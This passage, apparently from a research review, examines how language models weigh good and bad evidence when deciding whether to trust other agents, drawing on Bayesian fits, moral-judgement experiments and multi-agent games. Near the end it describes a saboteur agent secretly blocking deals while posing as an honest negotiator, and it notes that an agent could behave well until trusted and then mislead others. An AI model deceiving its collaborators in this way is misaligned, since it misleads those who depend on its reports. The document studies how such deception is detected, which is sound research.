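Whichever method one uses, the result is a reported belief. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring excessive agreement with users, defines a model's beliefs as the probabilities it gives when prompted, and doesn't assume they match anything inside the model. Choices with known costs are a useful second measure, but they can be misread. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on such choices about relying on, checking or helping an imperfect partner. In one scenario, the best policy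 was to keep a basic contract after the partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after it failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after success and a guaranteed contract after failure. They were right to choose more protection after failure than after success, but they chose too much both times, and an observer who saw only the choices might conclude that they distrusted the partner. GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally in 99% of decisions across the benchmark, so this problem doesn't arise with every model.

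### Separating prior trust from evidence weight

The experimenter can now fit the prior and the two weights in the formula for final log-odds. The numbers in this table are invented. As before, the good act has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the bad act 1/3.

| Invented model | No acts | One good act | One bad act | Rise | Fall | w+ | w− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 92% | 57% | 12 | 23 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
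| B | 50% | 62% | 27% | 12 | 23 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| C | 80% | 92% | 70% | 12 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Model A's trust rises by as many percentage points as Model B's after the good act, and falls by as many after the bad act. Model A is an ideal Bayesian with high prior trust, and the bad act correctly cuts its odds by a factor of three, from 4 to 1 down to 4 to 3. Model B starts at even odds, and the good act raises them only to about 1.6 to 1 when it should raise them to 3 to 1, so Model B gives good evidence less than half its proper weight. Model C gives bad evidence too little weight, even though it looks almost even-handed in percentage points.

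Three answers are just enough to calculate three unknowns, so they can't also test the formula. A test would need many records with different numbers of good and bad acts, including some with none. If one pair of weights fits short records but not long ones, the model isn't adding up evidence the way the formula assumes.

Kumaran and colleagues' study is a partial precedent for fitting separate weights. They divided each change in a model's confidence by the change an ideal Bayesian would make, and the ratio was 2.58 for advice that opposed the model's answer and 1.095 for advice that supported it. But they calculated these ratios from probabilities, and on that scale a confident model has less room to move up than down. For example, a judge who is 75% confident, hears from an adviser who is right 80% of the time, and gives all advice double its proper weight would score about 1.8 for opposing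 advice and 1.3 for supporting advice. The true difference between the weights may therefore be smaller than the reported ratios suggest. The study also measured the model's trust in its own answer rather than in another agent.

### Comparisons that identify the cause

If the fitted w− is higher than w+ for honesty, running the same test on ability would show whether the model overweights bad evidence in general or only evidence of moral wrongs. If a model follows the human pattern only because its own likelihoods reflect which acts are diagnostic, both weights should be near 1 in both domains.

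The order of acts needs to vary too. A model that gives extra weight to the most recent act will seem harsh if the lie always comes last and forgiving if it always comes first.

To compare how the model updates about people and about AI agents, the experimenter would keep the record identical and change only the description of who produced it. The model should give its likelihoods again for each target, because it might regard a false statement from an AI agent as a malfunction and the same statement from a person as a lie. That would change the likelihood ratio but not the evidence weight.

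Two more controls come from *Echoes of Deeds* (2026), which measured how stories about someone's moral history changed the choices models made in that person's role. One control replaced the moral history with an equally favourable one unrelated to morality, and only two of eight models responded more to the moral version. The other control attributed the good deeds to a different person. This weakened the effect in four models, but in three the other person's deeds still made a difference. In a trust test, a lie by some other agent should change trust in the target only as far as it is evidence about agents in general. Any larger change would suggest that the model is reacting to the tone of the text.

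The last comparison is between a base model and its tuned version. Both could complete the same sentence, such as "The auditor concluded that the agent was", and the experimenter would compare the probabilities of "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" as the next word. Imran and colleagues tested only base models and left tuned ones for later work. If the developer has also released a version from between instruction tuning and RLHF, the test could separate the effects of the two stages.

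### How close existing studies come

We found no study that runs this test in full. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Luna an opinion on a mild topic, such as whether difficulty is a necessary part of education, along with earlier remarks by another agent. The model estimated the chance that the agent's judgement on the topic was sound, before and after a new message that strongly agreed or disagreed with the model's opinion. The researchers converted the resulting 712 changes in trust, across twenty topics, to a scale similar to log-odds.

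In a Bayesian theory of these changes, disagreement from a trusted agent, or agreement from a distrusted one, is surprising, and the listener then revises whichever it is less sure of, its own opinion or its trust in the speaker. The theory predicted the direction of 86% of the changes, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured changes. So one model at low reasoning effort can update its trust in another agent roughly according to Bayes' rule.

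The experiment can't show whether good and bad evidence carried different weights, because the researchers fitted a single scale to all the changes. Each set of earlier remarks came with both an agreeing and a disagreeing message, so someone could reanalyse the data with two scales. Even then, the result would concern agreement rather than trustworthiness, since an agent that disagrees about education hasn't done anything dishonest.

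Two older studies cover smaller parts of the question. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a negativity test in which a model is given three good and three bad aspects of an object and has to pick which group weighs more. The test then replaces every aspect with its opposite, and a model counts as biased only if it favours the bad side both times. This controls for differences in severity, but an object's drawbacks are not evidence about anyone's character.

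*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) found that models choosing between options learned more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones. The pattern reversed for options they had not chosen. The paper's simulations indicated that this asymmetry was rational in the tasks tested. A model might judge an agent more generously if it had picked that agent, so a full test should vary whether the model or someone else picks the agent.

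### Artefacts that can imitate an asymmetry

The form of the question can change a model's answer. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, to answer as invented survey respondents. The models supported 74.5% of 210 value statements when they answered on a scale from 0 to 10, but 60.7% when they had to answer yes or no. Support also fell when they answered with 1 or 0, whichever digit meant support, so the drop did not depend on the word "no".

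In a second experiment, the models judged the tone of 213 news headlines. With the neutral labels K and L, they called 24.6% of headlines positive, compared with 39.9% on a continuous scale. When asked whether a headline was negative, so that "no" meant positive, they called 59.3% positive. The models therefore leaned towards negative judgements in a two-way choice and, separately, towards the word "no".

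If every question had the same format, a constant bias towards negative answers would look like low prior trust. If the experimenter instead measured initial trust on a scale and later trust with a yes/no question, the bias would look like an asymmetry. Every agent would seem to lose trust between the two measurements, so the experimenter would underestimate the effect of good acts and overestimate the effect of bad ones. Using one format throughout prevents this false asymmetry, and asking half the questions in reverse ("Is this agent untrustworthy?") reveals a preference for "no".

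Earlier verdicts in the same conversation are another source of error. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) had 12 models answer yes/no questions about code, online comments and meals. Each item came either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. Over 84,088 calls, a history of mostly "no" verdicts moved later verdicts 1.52 times as far as a history of mostly "yes". The overall effect was small. Verdicts shifted by about five percentage points on average, or d = −0.17 (d is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts). Temkit's software could not read 7% of the responses as yes or no. Depending on what those answers would have been, d could be anywhere from −0.32 to −0.03.

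The direction of the effect is less certain than its size. Temkit describes it as a drift towards "no", even after balanced histories. But the study's formula scores a mostly "no" history by the change in the share of "no" answers, and the average score was −0.113, so "no" became less common. In a follow-up on code review, both kinds of history also made GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B more likely to say "yes". Both models had given "yes" a probability of only 13–14% in a fresh conversation, so that probability had much more room to rise than to fall. *AMEL* is good evidence that earlier verdicts affect later ones, but weak evidence that they make a judge harsher.

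Five earlier exchanges shifted verdicts about as much as fifty in the main experiment, though one would expect fifty to shift them more if the models were accumulating evidence. In a trust test that put many records into one conversation, this effect could easily be mistaken for a difference between w+ and w−. Each record should therefore have its own conversation, and the same applies to systems that vet agents in batches. Models also rate gains and losses differently when they see the two together, which is another reason to keep good and bad records apart.

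The scoring software can create or hide an asymmetry. Temkit's first program for reading the answers had more patterns for recognising "no" than "yes", and it checked for "no" first. A balanced version reclassified 1,643 responses from "no" to "yes". In the data collected by then, this raised the ratio of the effect of negative histories to that of positive histories from 1.44 to 1.62.

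## How models combine one person's good and bad acts

Most records contain both good and bad acts. A judge might add up the evidence, as an ideal Bayesian does on the log-odds scale, or judge by the worst act alone. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how ten language models combine good and bad acts when choosing the morally better of two people. Their experiment is the best evidence so far on how models weigh good and bad acts shown together, but it concerns people rather than AI agents, and moral worth rather than trustworthiness.

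### From single acts to whole people

The researchers started with 229 short descriptions of acts, about two-thirds of them from published psychology studies. A language model labelled each act as an extreme wrong, a minor wrong, neutral, a minor virtue or an extreme virtue, and the median label from three human annotators matched the model's in 90% of cases. The models being tested never saw these labels. In each trial, a model read about one act by each of two people and had to say which person was morally better.

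Zhang and colleagues turned these choices into Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. Every act starts with 1000 points, and the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one act will beat the other:

expected chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

After each comparison, the winner gains 32 points multiplied by the chance it had of losing, and the loser loses the same number. A win between equals is worth 16 points. An act rated 200 points above its opponent should win 76% of the time, so it gains 8 points if it wins and loses 24 if it doesn't.

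For the second stage, the researchers picked 20 acts, one at each of the four non-neutral levels in each of five areas of morality (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). They paired every two acts from different areas to make 160 profiles, each of a person who had done both. The models compared these profiles in the same way, with each profile's two acts in random order. The two stages together produced 29,134 choices.

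If a model simply adds up a person's acts, the sum of the two act ratings should predict the rating of the profile. It mostly did, explaining 73% of the variance in profile ratings on average, from 56% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3.5-Flash. Each extra point in the sum went with only 0.86 extra points in the profile rating on average, so profile ratings were somewhat closer together than the sums. The rating procedure caused some of this compression. The researchers tested an artificial judge that always adds, using the same two stages, and its profile ratings rose by 0.97 points per extra point in the sum instead of 1. Correcting for that raised the models' average to 0.89.

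A good fit of this kind doesn't prove that models add, because almost any rule that rates people higher for better acts would also fit well. Profiles of two acts also can't distinguish adding from averaging, because the average of two numbers is always half their sum. The difference would matter a lot for longer records, since a judge that adds, unlike one that averages, will trust an agent more after fifty honest acts than after five.

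### The premium on extreme acts

To test whether the effects of a person's acts simply add up, Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds of people. The first had one extreme virtue and one minor wrong; for example, one person pulled a stranger and a baby from a burning vehicle and, as a college president, sang a rival school's fight song at a pep rally. The second had two minor virtues, such as enforcing a rule and giving a homeless person a spare sandwich.

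The average sum of the act ratings was almost the same in the two groups (2119 and 2120), so a judge that added up the act ratings would rate the groups about equally. All ten models rated the first group higher, by an average of 35 points (95% confidence interval 24.5 to 43.0), a difference the researchers call the extremity premium. The premium was 38 points for Llama 3.1 8B, an older and much smaller model.

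By the Elo formula, a profile with a 35-point lead wins about 55% of the time, a slight preference. The models' real preference may be stronger, because each profile took part in only 15 comparisons, too few for ratings to spread far from the starting value of 1000.

The premium remained in several checks. It was 37 points when the researchers regrouped the profiles by the human labels, and 40 points when they compared only profiles whose sums lay within 20 points of each other. However, all of these checks reuse the same 20 acts, and the confidence intervals account for noise in the models' choices but not for which acts were used. Some acts are also odd examples of their level. The "minor virtues" include a healthcare worker volunteering to treat highly contagious patients during a deadly epidemic, and this act appears in four of the ten profiles with two minor virtues. If models do favour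 extreme acts, counting this one as minor should have made the premium smaller.

A more serious concern is that the ratings understate the value the model gives to outstanding acts. An act's rating can't rise very far in about 15 comparisons, even if it wins nearly all of them. A model that strictly added would then seem to give extreme virtues a premium, because the researchers would be adding up ratings that were too low. Dropping the profiles with acts that had won or lost every comparison raised the premium to 43 points, which is reassuring. However, an act that lost once or twice could also have too low a rating. The researchers also fitted a curve to the summed ratings, but this can't correct errors in the ratings of individual acts. Giving the artificial judge more widely spaced values for extreme acts could help show whether a false premium appears, but Zhang and colleagues used the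 judge only to correct the slope.

The study shows convincingly that an extreme act affects a model's overall view of a person more than ratings of single acts predict. It gives weaker evidence that models weight an act more heavily when combining it with others than when judging it alone.

The researchers also report that, among people with worse records, those with two minor wrongs ranked above those with an extreme wrong and a minor virtue. The sums in these two groups were less closely matched, so adding alone could explain some of the difference.

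### How people combine good and bad deeds

Experiments on people suggest that bad deeds have more influence than adding would allow. In Birnbaum's *Morality Judgments* (1972), 138 students in two experiments rated how wrong it would be to do both of two things, such as pocketing a waitress's tip and poisoning a neighbour's dog. Averaging the ratings of the separate acts predicted the ratings of the pairs very well, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.95. But the further apart the two acts were, the more the rating of the pair fell below their average, towards the worse act. Including a term for the difference between the two acts explained more than half of the variance that averaging did not. The 73% that Zhang and colleagues found is therefore compatible with a rule quite different from adding.

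One of Birnbaum's explanations is that a mild misdeed is compatible with a wide range of moral judgements and a serious one with only a narrow range, so the serious one largely determines the overall judgement. On one of the study's scales, where higher is better, keeping a dime from a telephone booth scores 5.50 with a spread of 1.81, and poisoning the dog scores 0 with a spread of 1.00. If each act is weighted in inverse proportion to its spread, the average for the pair is 1.96, well below the unweighted average of 2.75. Birnbaum also suggested that serious misdeeds might receive more weight because they are rarer and so more informative, an early version of the diagnosticity account.

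These experiments included only bad acts, so the worse of the two was always the more extreme one as well. According to a summary by Zhang and colleagues, Riskey and Birnbaum mixed good and bad deeds in an experiment two years later and found that the worst deed had the most influence and that good deeds only partly made up for it.

Johnson and Ahn report the same partial offsetting across nine studies in *Principles of moral accounting*. They illustrate it with someone who litters and then picks up an equal amount of rubbish. On their account, people would blame this person less than someone who only litters, but still somewhat, even though the street is as clean as before. Picking up twice as much would hardly reduce the blame further. They argue that people treat the acts as evidence of character instead of calculating the net harm, and a larger clean-up reveals little more about character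 than a smaller one.

People also respond to how extreme a behaviour is, as well as to whether it is good or bad. In *Attention and weight in person perception* (Fiske, 1980), 126 undergraduates looked at photographs of people behaving in more or less sociable and civic-minded ways, then rated how likeable each person was. Extreme behaviour and negative behaviour both carried extra weight in the ratings, and the students looked at both for longer. Likeability is not the same as moral character, but the experiment shows that one judge can have both tendencies, so finding one in a language model does not rule out the other.

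### Whether models respond to extremity or to badness

The two contrasts in the model study help to separate these tendencies. The models ranked a person with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong above a person who had done nothing wrong. That order should have been reversed if any wrong counted for more than its rating implied. The models also gave a low ranking to people with an extreme wrong and a minor virtue. A rule that gives extra weight to the most extreme act, good or bad, predicts both results, while a rule under which the worst act dominates predicts only the low ranking.

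This is evidence against a general penalty for wrongdoing. It does not show that models treat extreme wrongs and extreme virtues alike, because neither contrast sets an extreme wrong against an extreme virtue. The most direct test would compare the 20 profiles that combine the two with profiles that have the same sum but combine a minor virtue and a minor wrong. One of the 20 describes a judge who defied death threats to rule fairly and also recruited friends and family into a fraudulent scheme. If extreme wrongs weigh more than extreme virtues, these 20 profiles should rank lower.

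Zhang and colleagues plot the average rating of these profiles but make no such comparison. In their appendix, they calculate "moral exchange rates". For instance, one step of loyalty has about the same effect as 1.57 steps of care. They assume that a step has the same effect among wrongs as among virtues, so these rates can't show a difference between the two. The researchers have released the models' choices, so someone else could make the comparison.

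Twenty-five people also judged ten pairs of profiles. In five pairs, one profile was the clear favourite by summed ratings, and participants agreed with the models in 91% of their choices. In the other five, one person had an extreme virtue and a minor wrong, and the other had two minor virtues. Agreement on these pairs fell to 62.4%, with a confidence interval (49% to 76%) that includes 50%. All ten models ranked the same person higher in each of these five pairs.

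People seem to share the models' preference in a weaker or more variable form. A model's ranking summarises many choices, while each participant chose once per pair, so comparing them directly exaggerates how much firmer the models' preference is. The closest human equivalent to a model's ranking is the majority verdict, and in all five pairs a majority of between 56% and 72% sided with the models. Forsyth (1985), in *Individual Differences in Information Integration During Moral Judgment*, offers one reason for the variability. People with different ethical outlooks combined norms and consequences differently, and some discounted a person's respect for a norm when the consequences were extremely bad. The 25 participants saw no matching pairs from the negative side, so the study can't show whether people and models differ over extreme wrongs, where the older experiments found that the worst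 deed dominated.

Giving extreme virtues extra weight may be reasonable. Few people would suffer burns to rescue a stranger, so by the diagnosticity account the rescue is stronger evidence of someone's character than giving away a sandwich. But it is stronger evidence of courage and concern for others than of honesty, and only a few of the 20 acts involve deceit. A model that vets an accounting agent should not excuse a false entry because the agent once did something heroic. Models in the experiment judged who was morally better overall, so the results can't show whether a model would judge honesty separately from courage and concern for others.

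The models pick the better of two people without rating how much they trust either, so one can't estimate their prior trust, w+ or w− from these choices. The two acts appear together, with no measurement of trust after the first. All the models tested were finished products, so the results don't show whether preference training contributed to the premium.

### What models count as a bad act

A judge must decide whether an act is good or bad before weighing it, and for some acts this depends on whom they affect. Refusing to help a colleague is usually a bad sign, but refusing to help a known cheat may be a good one. Researchers study such cases using models of indirect reciprocity, in which people help those with good reputations and earn a good reputation by how they treat others.

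In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models released between 2023 and 2025 on 43,200 cases each. In each case, one person asks another for something, such as money or food, and the other either helps or refuses. The prompt gives the reputation of the person asking, and the model must label the other person "good" or "bad".

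Every model except Llama 2 7B generally called people good for helping a recipient with a good reputation and bad for refusing, but the models disagreed when the recipient had a bad reputation. Theorists have named four consistent rules for judging these cases, which differ only in how they treat people who deal with bad recipients. For each rule, Pires and colleagues simulated a population of 100 that adopted it, in which everyone could see reputations and recipients gained five times what helpers gave up.

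| Rule | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Cooperation in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | 51% |
| Simple standing | good | good | 75% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |
| Stern judging | bad | good | 96% |

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing. They rated helping anyone as good but differed in whether they rated refusing a bad recipient as acceptable. In most families, newer and larger models were closer to simple standing, so their ratings depended more on the recipient's reputation. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed image scoring with shunning, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule for bad recipients.

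The simulation doesn't show that stern judging is the best rule for a model to have. When the simulated people formed private opinions of one another, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's rule fell almost to zero. Cooperation fell less under rules close to image scoring, because they ignore the recipient's reputation and so give observers less to disagree about.

The labels also changed with details that should have mattered less. Nearly all the models judged somewhat differently depending on the gender and apparent cultural background of the names, and the wording of the request had a larger effect. The labels varied more when the request was vague (Liam needs help) than when it was specific (Alice needs money to eat).

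More recent models don't clearly continue the move towards simple standing. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about a game in which three players each decide whether to pay into a common pot, which is then multiplied and shared equally among them. The prompts gave each player's reputation, and the models judged whether one player's action was acceptable, 50 times for every combination. The actions were called "X" and "Y" to avoid loaded words such as "defect". By default, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of refusing in almost every situation, which is close to image scoring.

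The researchers then added theory to the prompts. One prompt described rules that sustain cooperation between two players, and another explained that withholding help can be an acceptable sanction against people with bad reputations. Both made the models more willing to approve of refusing to help, particularly when the other two players were both bad. With one good and one bad partner, the models still approved of a good player's refusal only in a minority of cases. Because the prompts nearly stated the desired answer, the results show that models can apply such a principle when told about it, but not that they already hold it.

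Wei and colleagues conclude that current models are "overly forgiving". In their mathematical analysis, cooperation in groups is most stable when good players stop contributing as soon as one partner is bad, and the models mostly rejected that policy. But refusing to contribute in this game also costs the good partner a share of the pot, so a model might disapprove out of fairness to that partner rather than leniency towards the bad one. The models' default verdicts are also strict towards players who refuse to support a free rider.

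A model can misjudge trustworthiness by using the wrong likelihood ratio for an act, even if it weights good and bad evidence correctly. Suppose trustworthy agents refuse to work with a known fraudster 90% of the time and untrustworthy agents 45% of the time. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and should raise the probability that an agent is trustworthy from 50% to 67%. A model that scores every refusal as uncooperative would lower its estimate instead. It would look harsh in an experiment with many justified refusals and lenient in one where many agents helped wrongdoers.

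GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also approved of contributions by players with bad reputations. People may be less even-handed, since *Moral contamination* (2023) reports that an actor's ethical history affects how people see the actor's good deeds but not the bad ones. However, the models were asked whether the act was acceptable, and someone can approve of a cheat's donation without trusting the cheat more.

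## How models gain and lose trust over repeated dealings

In the experiments on combining acts, the judge learned everything about a person at once. A model in a working system deals with the same agents many times, so its trust should change as their records grow. Yujiao Chen studied this in *Trust Between AI Agents*, where models decided how closely to check a teammate that was sometimes wrong. The bad evidence was wrong answers, so the study is about reliability and provides little evidence about honesty.

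### A game in which checking costs money

Four agents must submit a four-part password to escape a room. Each part is the answer to an easy arithmetic puzzle, and each agent gets one puzzle. Agents can see who has endorsed an answer to each puzzle, but not one another's answers. In every round, an agent can pass, pay a coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, a randomly chosen agent dies. Agents start with four coins and keep what is left if they escape.

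Three of the agents are copies of the same model. The fourth, the partner, is a script whose answers Chen controlled. Nobody tells the copies when the partner is wrong. They can find out by paying to solve the partner's puzzle and getting a different answer, or infer that some answer was wrong when a volunteer dies.

As before, trust means that a model checks less than the same model does when it has no memory of earlier games. The ordinary version carries a running summary from one game to the next.

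The table shows the average number of checks the three copies together made per game, and the share of those checks aimed at the partner.

| Model | Checks: no memory | Checks: partner always right | Checks: partner wrong in game 1 only | Share on partner: no memory | Share on partner: wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24.3% | 24.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 23.6% | 24.7% |
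| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7.1% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14.4% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 25.6% | 21.7% |

When the partner was always right, the four larger models cut their checks by 58% to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed how much it checked. GPT-5.4 Mini made a smaller cut, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that cut was statistically significant.

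These totals also include checks on the other copies, so they measure trust in the whole team. Multiplying each total by the partner's share gives a rough figure for the partner alone. By this estimate, Opus's checks of its partner fell from about 1.2 to 0.16 per game, so its trust in the partner grew a great deal.

### After one early failure

In another set of runs, the partner got the first game wrong and the next ten right. Chen concludes that an early failure delays and weakens trust, but the effect varied by model. Opus and GPT-5.1 checked more than they did with a perfect partner but less than without memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as it did without memory. Sonnet checked no more than it did with a perfect partner and didn't shift its checks towards the partner.

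Sonnet's large drop from 5.30 checks may come partly from trust in the partner, but Sonnet may also have learned that games usually go well or that coins are worth saving. The comparison is also slightly inexact, because runs with a perfect partner continued until behaviour settled, while runs with failures lasted eleven games.

Models also differed in which agents they checked. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed a much larger share of their checks at the partner, while Opus and Sonnet spread theirs across the team as before. A model's total number of checks can therefore fall even when it trusts one agent less. GPT-5.1 made fewer than half as many checks as its memoryless version, but it checked the partner nearly three times as often (roughly 0.56 times a game, against 0.20). After one error and ten correct answers, it was more suspicious of the partner than it would be of a stranger,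 whereas Opus checked the partner less than half as often as it would a stranger.

Checking everyone wastes coins on teammates that did nothing wrong. But a volunteer's death shows only that some part of the password was wrong, so a copy that learned of the error this way had some reason to suspect the whole team.

### Why slow recovery is not proof of bias

Chen reports that trust recovers more slowly than it forms, and compares this with the human tendency to give bad impressions more weight. The paper gives no rate for either process. Its evidence is that at the end of the eleven games, models usually still checked more than with a perfect partner.

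An unbiased judge would show the same pattern. With the 98% and 80% rates from the refund example and even starting odds, a judge should be 90% confident that the agent is trustworthy after eleven correct answers, but only 43% confident after one error followed by ten correct answers. Each correct answer raises the log-odds by the same amount in both cases, but the error first lowers the judge's confidence to 9%. The next correct answer then adds only about 2 percentage points, compared with 5 when confidence is at 50%, so recovery looks slower even though the judge weighs every answer correctly.

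Failures deserve more weight than successes here, even though this is a test of ability. A competent agent almost never gets one- or two-digit arithmetic wrong, so an error is strong evidence of a fault.

Chen's experiment shows that models can withdraw trust after failures, though each result comes from only five to ten runs. It doesn't compare the models' updates with those of an ideal Bayesian, so w+ and w− could both be 1 or could differ widely.

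The best evidence that failures break established trust comes from runs in which the partner was right for three games and then wrong for two. Sonnet's average rose from 2.20 checks to 2.87, and Opus's from 1.33 to 2.51. These averages exclude the two games with errors but include the three before them, so they probably understate how much the models checked afterwards.

### Two failures close together

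Chen also varied when the partner failed, and published the full figures for the two Claude models.

| Games in which the partner was wrong | Opus: checks per game | Opus: share on partner | Sonnet: checks per game | Sonnet: share on partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 12.3% | 2.20 | 24.0% |
| 1 | 2.11 | 24.6% | 2.19 | 24.7% |
| 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 52.7% | 2.13 | 57.3% |
| 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 36.8% | 2.11 | 23.7% |
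| 4 and 5 | 2.51 | 27.4% | 2.87 | 38.8% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.59 | 59.4% | 2.15 | 44.8% |

Two failures in a row at the start led Sonnet to aim 57.3% of its checks at the partner. When the two failures were four games apart, the share was 23.7%, about the same as after no failures. Opus showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The timing affected whom both models checked but hardly changed their total number of checks.

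A judge that only counted good and bad answers would reach the same opinion whether the two failures were adjacent or spread apart, because their order wouldn't matter. A more sophisticated judge, which allows for the partner breaking down and being repaired, can react more strongly when the failures are spread apart. Suppose a working partner is wrong 2% of the time and a broken one half the time, and that the partner has a 10% chance of switching between these states after each game. A judge that starts at even odds would put the chance that the partner is broken at 43% on average after two adjacent failures, and at 58% after two spread apart (averaged over the games in which the partner was right, as in Chen's figures). A second failure right after the first adds little because the judge already suspects that the partner is broken, whereas a later one renews that suspicion after trust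 has begun to return.

Chen suggests that the models' running summaries are responsible, because two failures in a row fit the simple story that the partner is unreliable, while two scattered failures may not. This is plausible, but the models may also have seen different evidence. After three correct games, the copies may have been checking the partner less, so they could have missed its error in game 5 or learned of it only through a volunteer's death, without knowing who was responsible. After an error in game 1, they may have been watching closely enough to catch the one in game 2. Chen has released the raw logs, so someone could check how many errors the copies noticed.

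Clustered failures also didn't always leave more suspicion. Opus aimed a smaller share at the partner after failures in games 4 and 5 than after failures in games 1 and 5. Averaging explains at least part of this, because three of the nine games counted for the games 4 and 5 schedule came before the partner had done anything wrong. Opus's share rose to 39% by the last three games, still below the 55% it showed at the same stage after failures in games 1 and 2. A good start seems to have softened the effect of later failures on Opus. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ended up more suspicious of a partner that failed after a good start than of one that failed in the first two games (92% against 82% for GPT-5.1, and 43% against 21% for Gemini). With only ten runs for each schedule, these differences between models could easily be noise.

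Models lost coins in this game by being too suspicious. GPT-5.1 kept the most coins on every schedule, averaging 3.80 out of 4 with a perfect partner and 2.60 when the partner failed three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the fewest, between 0.69 and 1.17, and 99% of its deaths in the runs with failures happened because nobody volunteered. But the rules penalize indecision heavily, and a game that penalized mistakes more could reverse the ranking. Even in this game, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.1 with a perfect partner but fell to 1.86 coins when the partner's failures were spread apart.

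### Whether models use a record at all

A model might identify which source has been reliable and still not use that information when choosing an answer. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Epistemic Context Learning* with two models of about three billion parameters, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. Each model answered a maths or coding question after seeing two peers' answers. It also saw the peers' answers to five earlier questions, but had to work out for itself which were right. One peer had always been right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained the models with rewards for correct final answers.

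In the test, they swapped the peers' roles, so that the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer and the other gave a right one. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. But when the peers explained their reasoning, accuracy changed by only −5.4 to +2.7 points across the two models and two kinds of question. When they gave only their answers, accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in three cases and rose by 8 in the fourth. The test sets were small (the percentages are consistent with 37 maths and 74 coding questions), so the smaller changes amount to one or two questions.

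Ignoring a peer's record can be sensible if a model can tell from the reasoning which answer is right, but the models weren't good at this. When both peers gave wrong answers, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 20–49%, even though the models could see the reasoning. They seem to have picked the more convincing answer without checking that either was correct. In the log-odds formula, both evidence weights were close to zero when the models decided, which would make a model look lenient toward bad records and unresponsive to good ones.

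Zhou and colleagues found that splitting the task into two steps helped. The model first reads only the history and writes a profile of each peer. It then answers the new question using the profiles and the peers' current answers, without the history. On coding questions with bare answers, this raised untrained Qwen's accuracy from 50% to 76% and untrained Llama's from 38% to 64%.

Larger models can usually recognise a good record. In a harder version with four peers, frontier models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro named the most reliable one more than 85% of the time. Under the two-stage method they also acted on this judgement, and swapping the peers' roles lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash by more than 40%. The researchers wanted models to rely on peers' records in this way, but doing so is also dangerous, because an agent could behave well until others trusted it and then mislead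 them.

The study can't show whether good answers affect trust more than bad ones, because the first test gave one peer a perfect record and the other a very poor one.

### Spotting a saboteur without acting on it

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studied the same gap among agents that negotiate repeatedly. Five parties bargain over the terms of a project, and a deal needs four votes. One party is a saboteur that secretly wants no deal but must appear to be an ordinary negotiator. The same five parties play 20 games. Trust ratings range from 0 to 1 and start at 0.5. After each game, every agent rates its trust in each of the others and carries only these ratings into the next game.

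In the main setting, the honest agents ranked the saboteur below every other party in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments by the fifth game, depending on the model and the rating method. They were also less willing to accept proposals from parties they distrusted.

Trust ratings alone did not significantly increase the number of deals, although four honest parties could always have reached one without the saboteur. In the setting with the largest gains, Grok 4.1 Fast reached a deal in 45.5% of games without ratings, 35.5% to 45% with ratings alone, and 58% to 68.5% with ratings and instructions on how to use them.

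To test whether the instructions helped by improving the ratings, the researchers gave instructed agents the ratings that uninstructed agents had formed. Deals became more common by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, about as large an improvement as when the instructed agents formed their own ratings. Instructions did not reliably help when the ratings were random or all fixed at 0.5. Grok's uninstructed agents therefore had useful beliefs about whom to trust but failed to act on them, much like the models in Sobotka and colleagues' games.

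Gemini 2.5 Flash formed the most accurate ratings but gained less from them. In most of its failed games, a deal that suited every honest party was lost because one of them held out for better terms and voted "no" with the saboteur. That party had usually identified the saboteur, but its private reasoning rarely included the fact that the saboteur's "no" made its own vote decisive.

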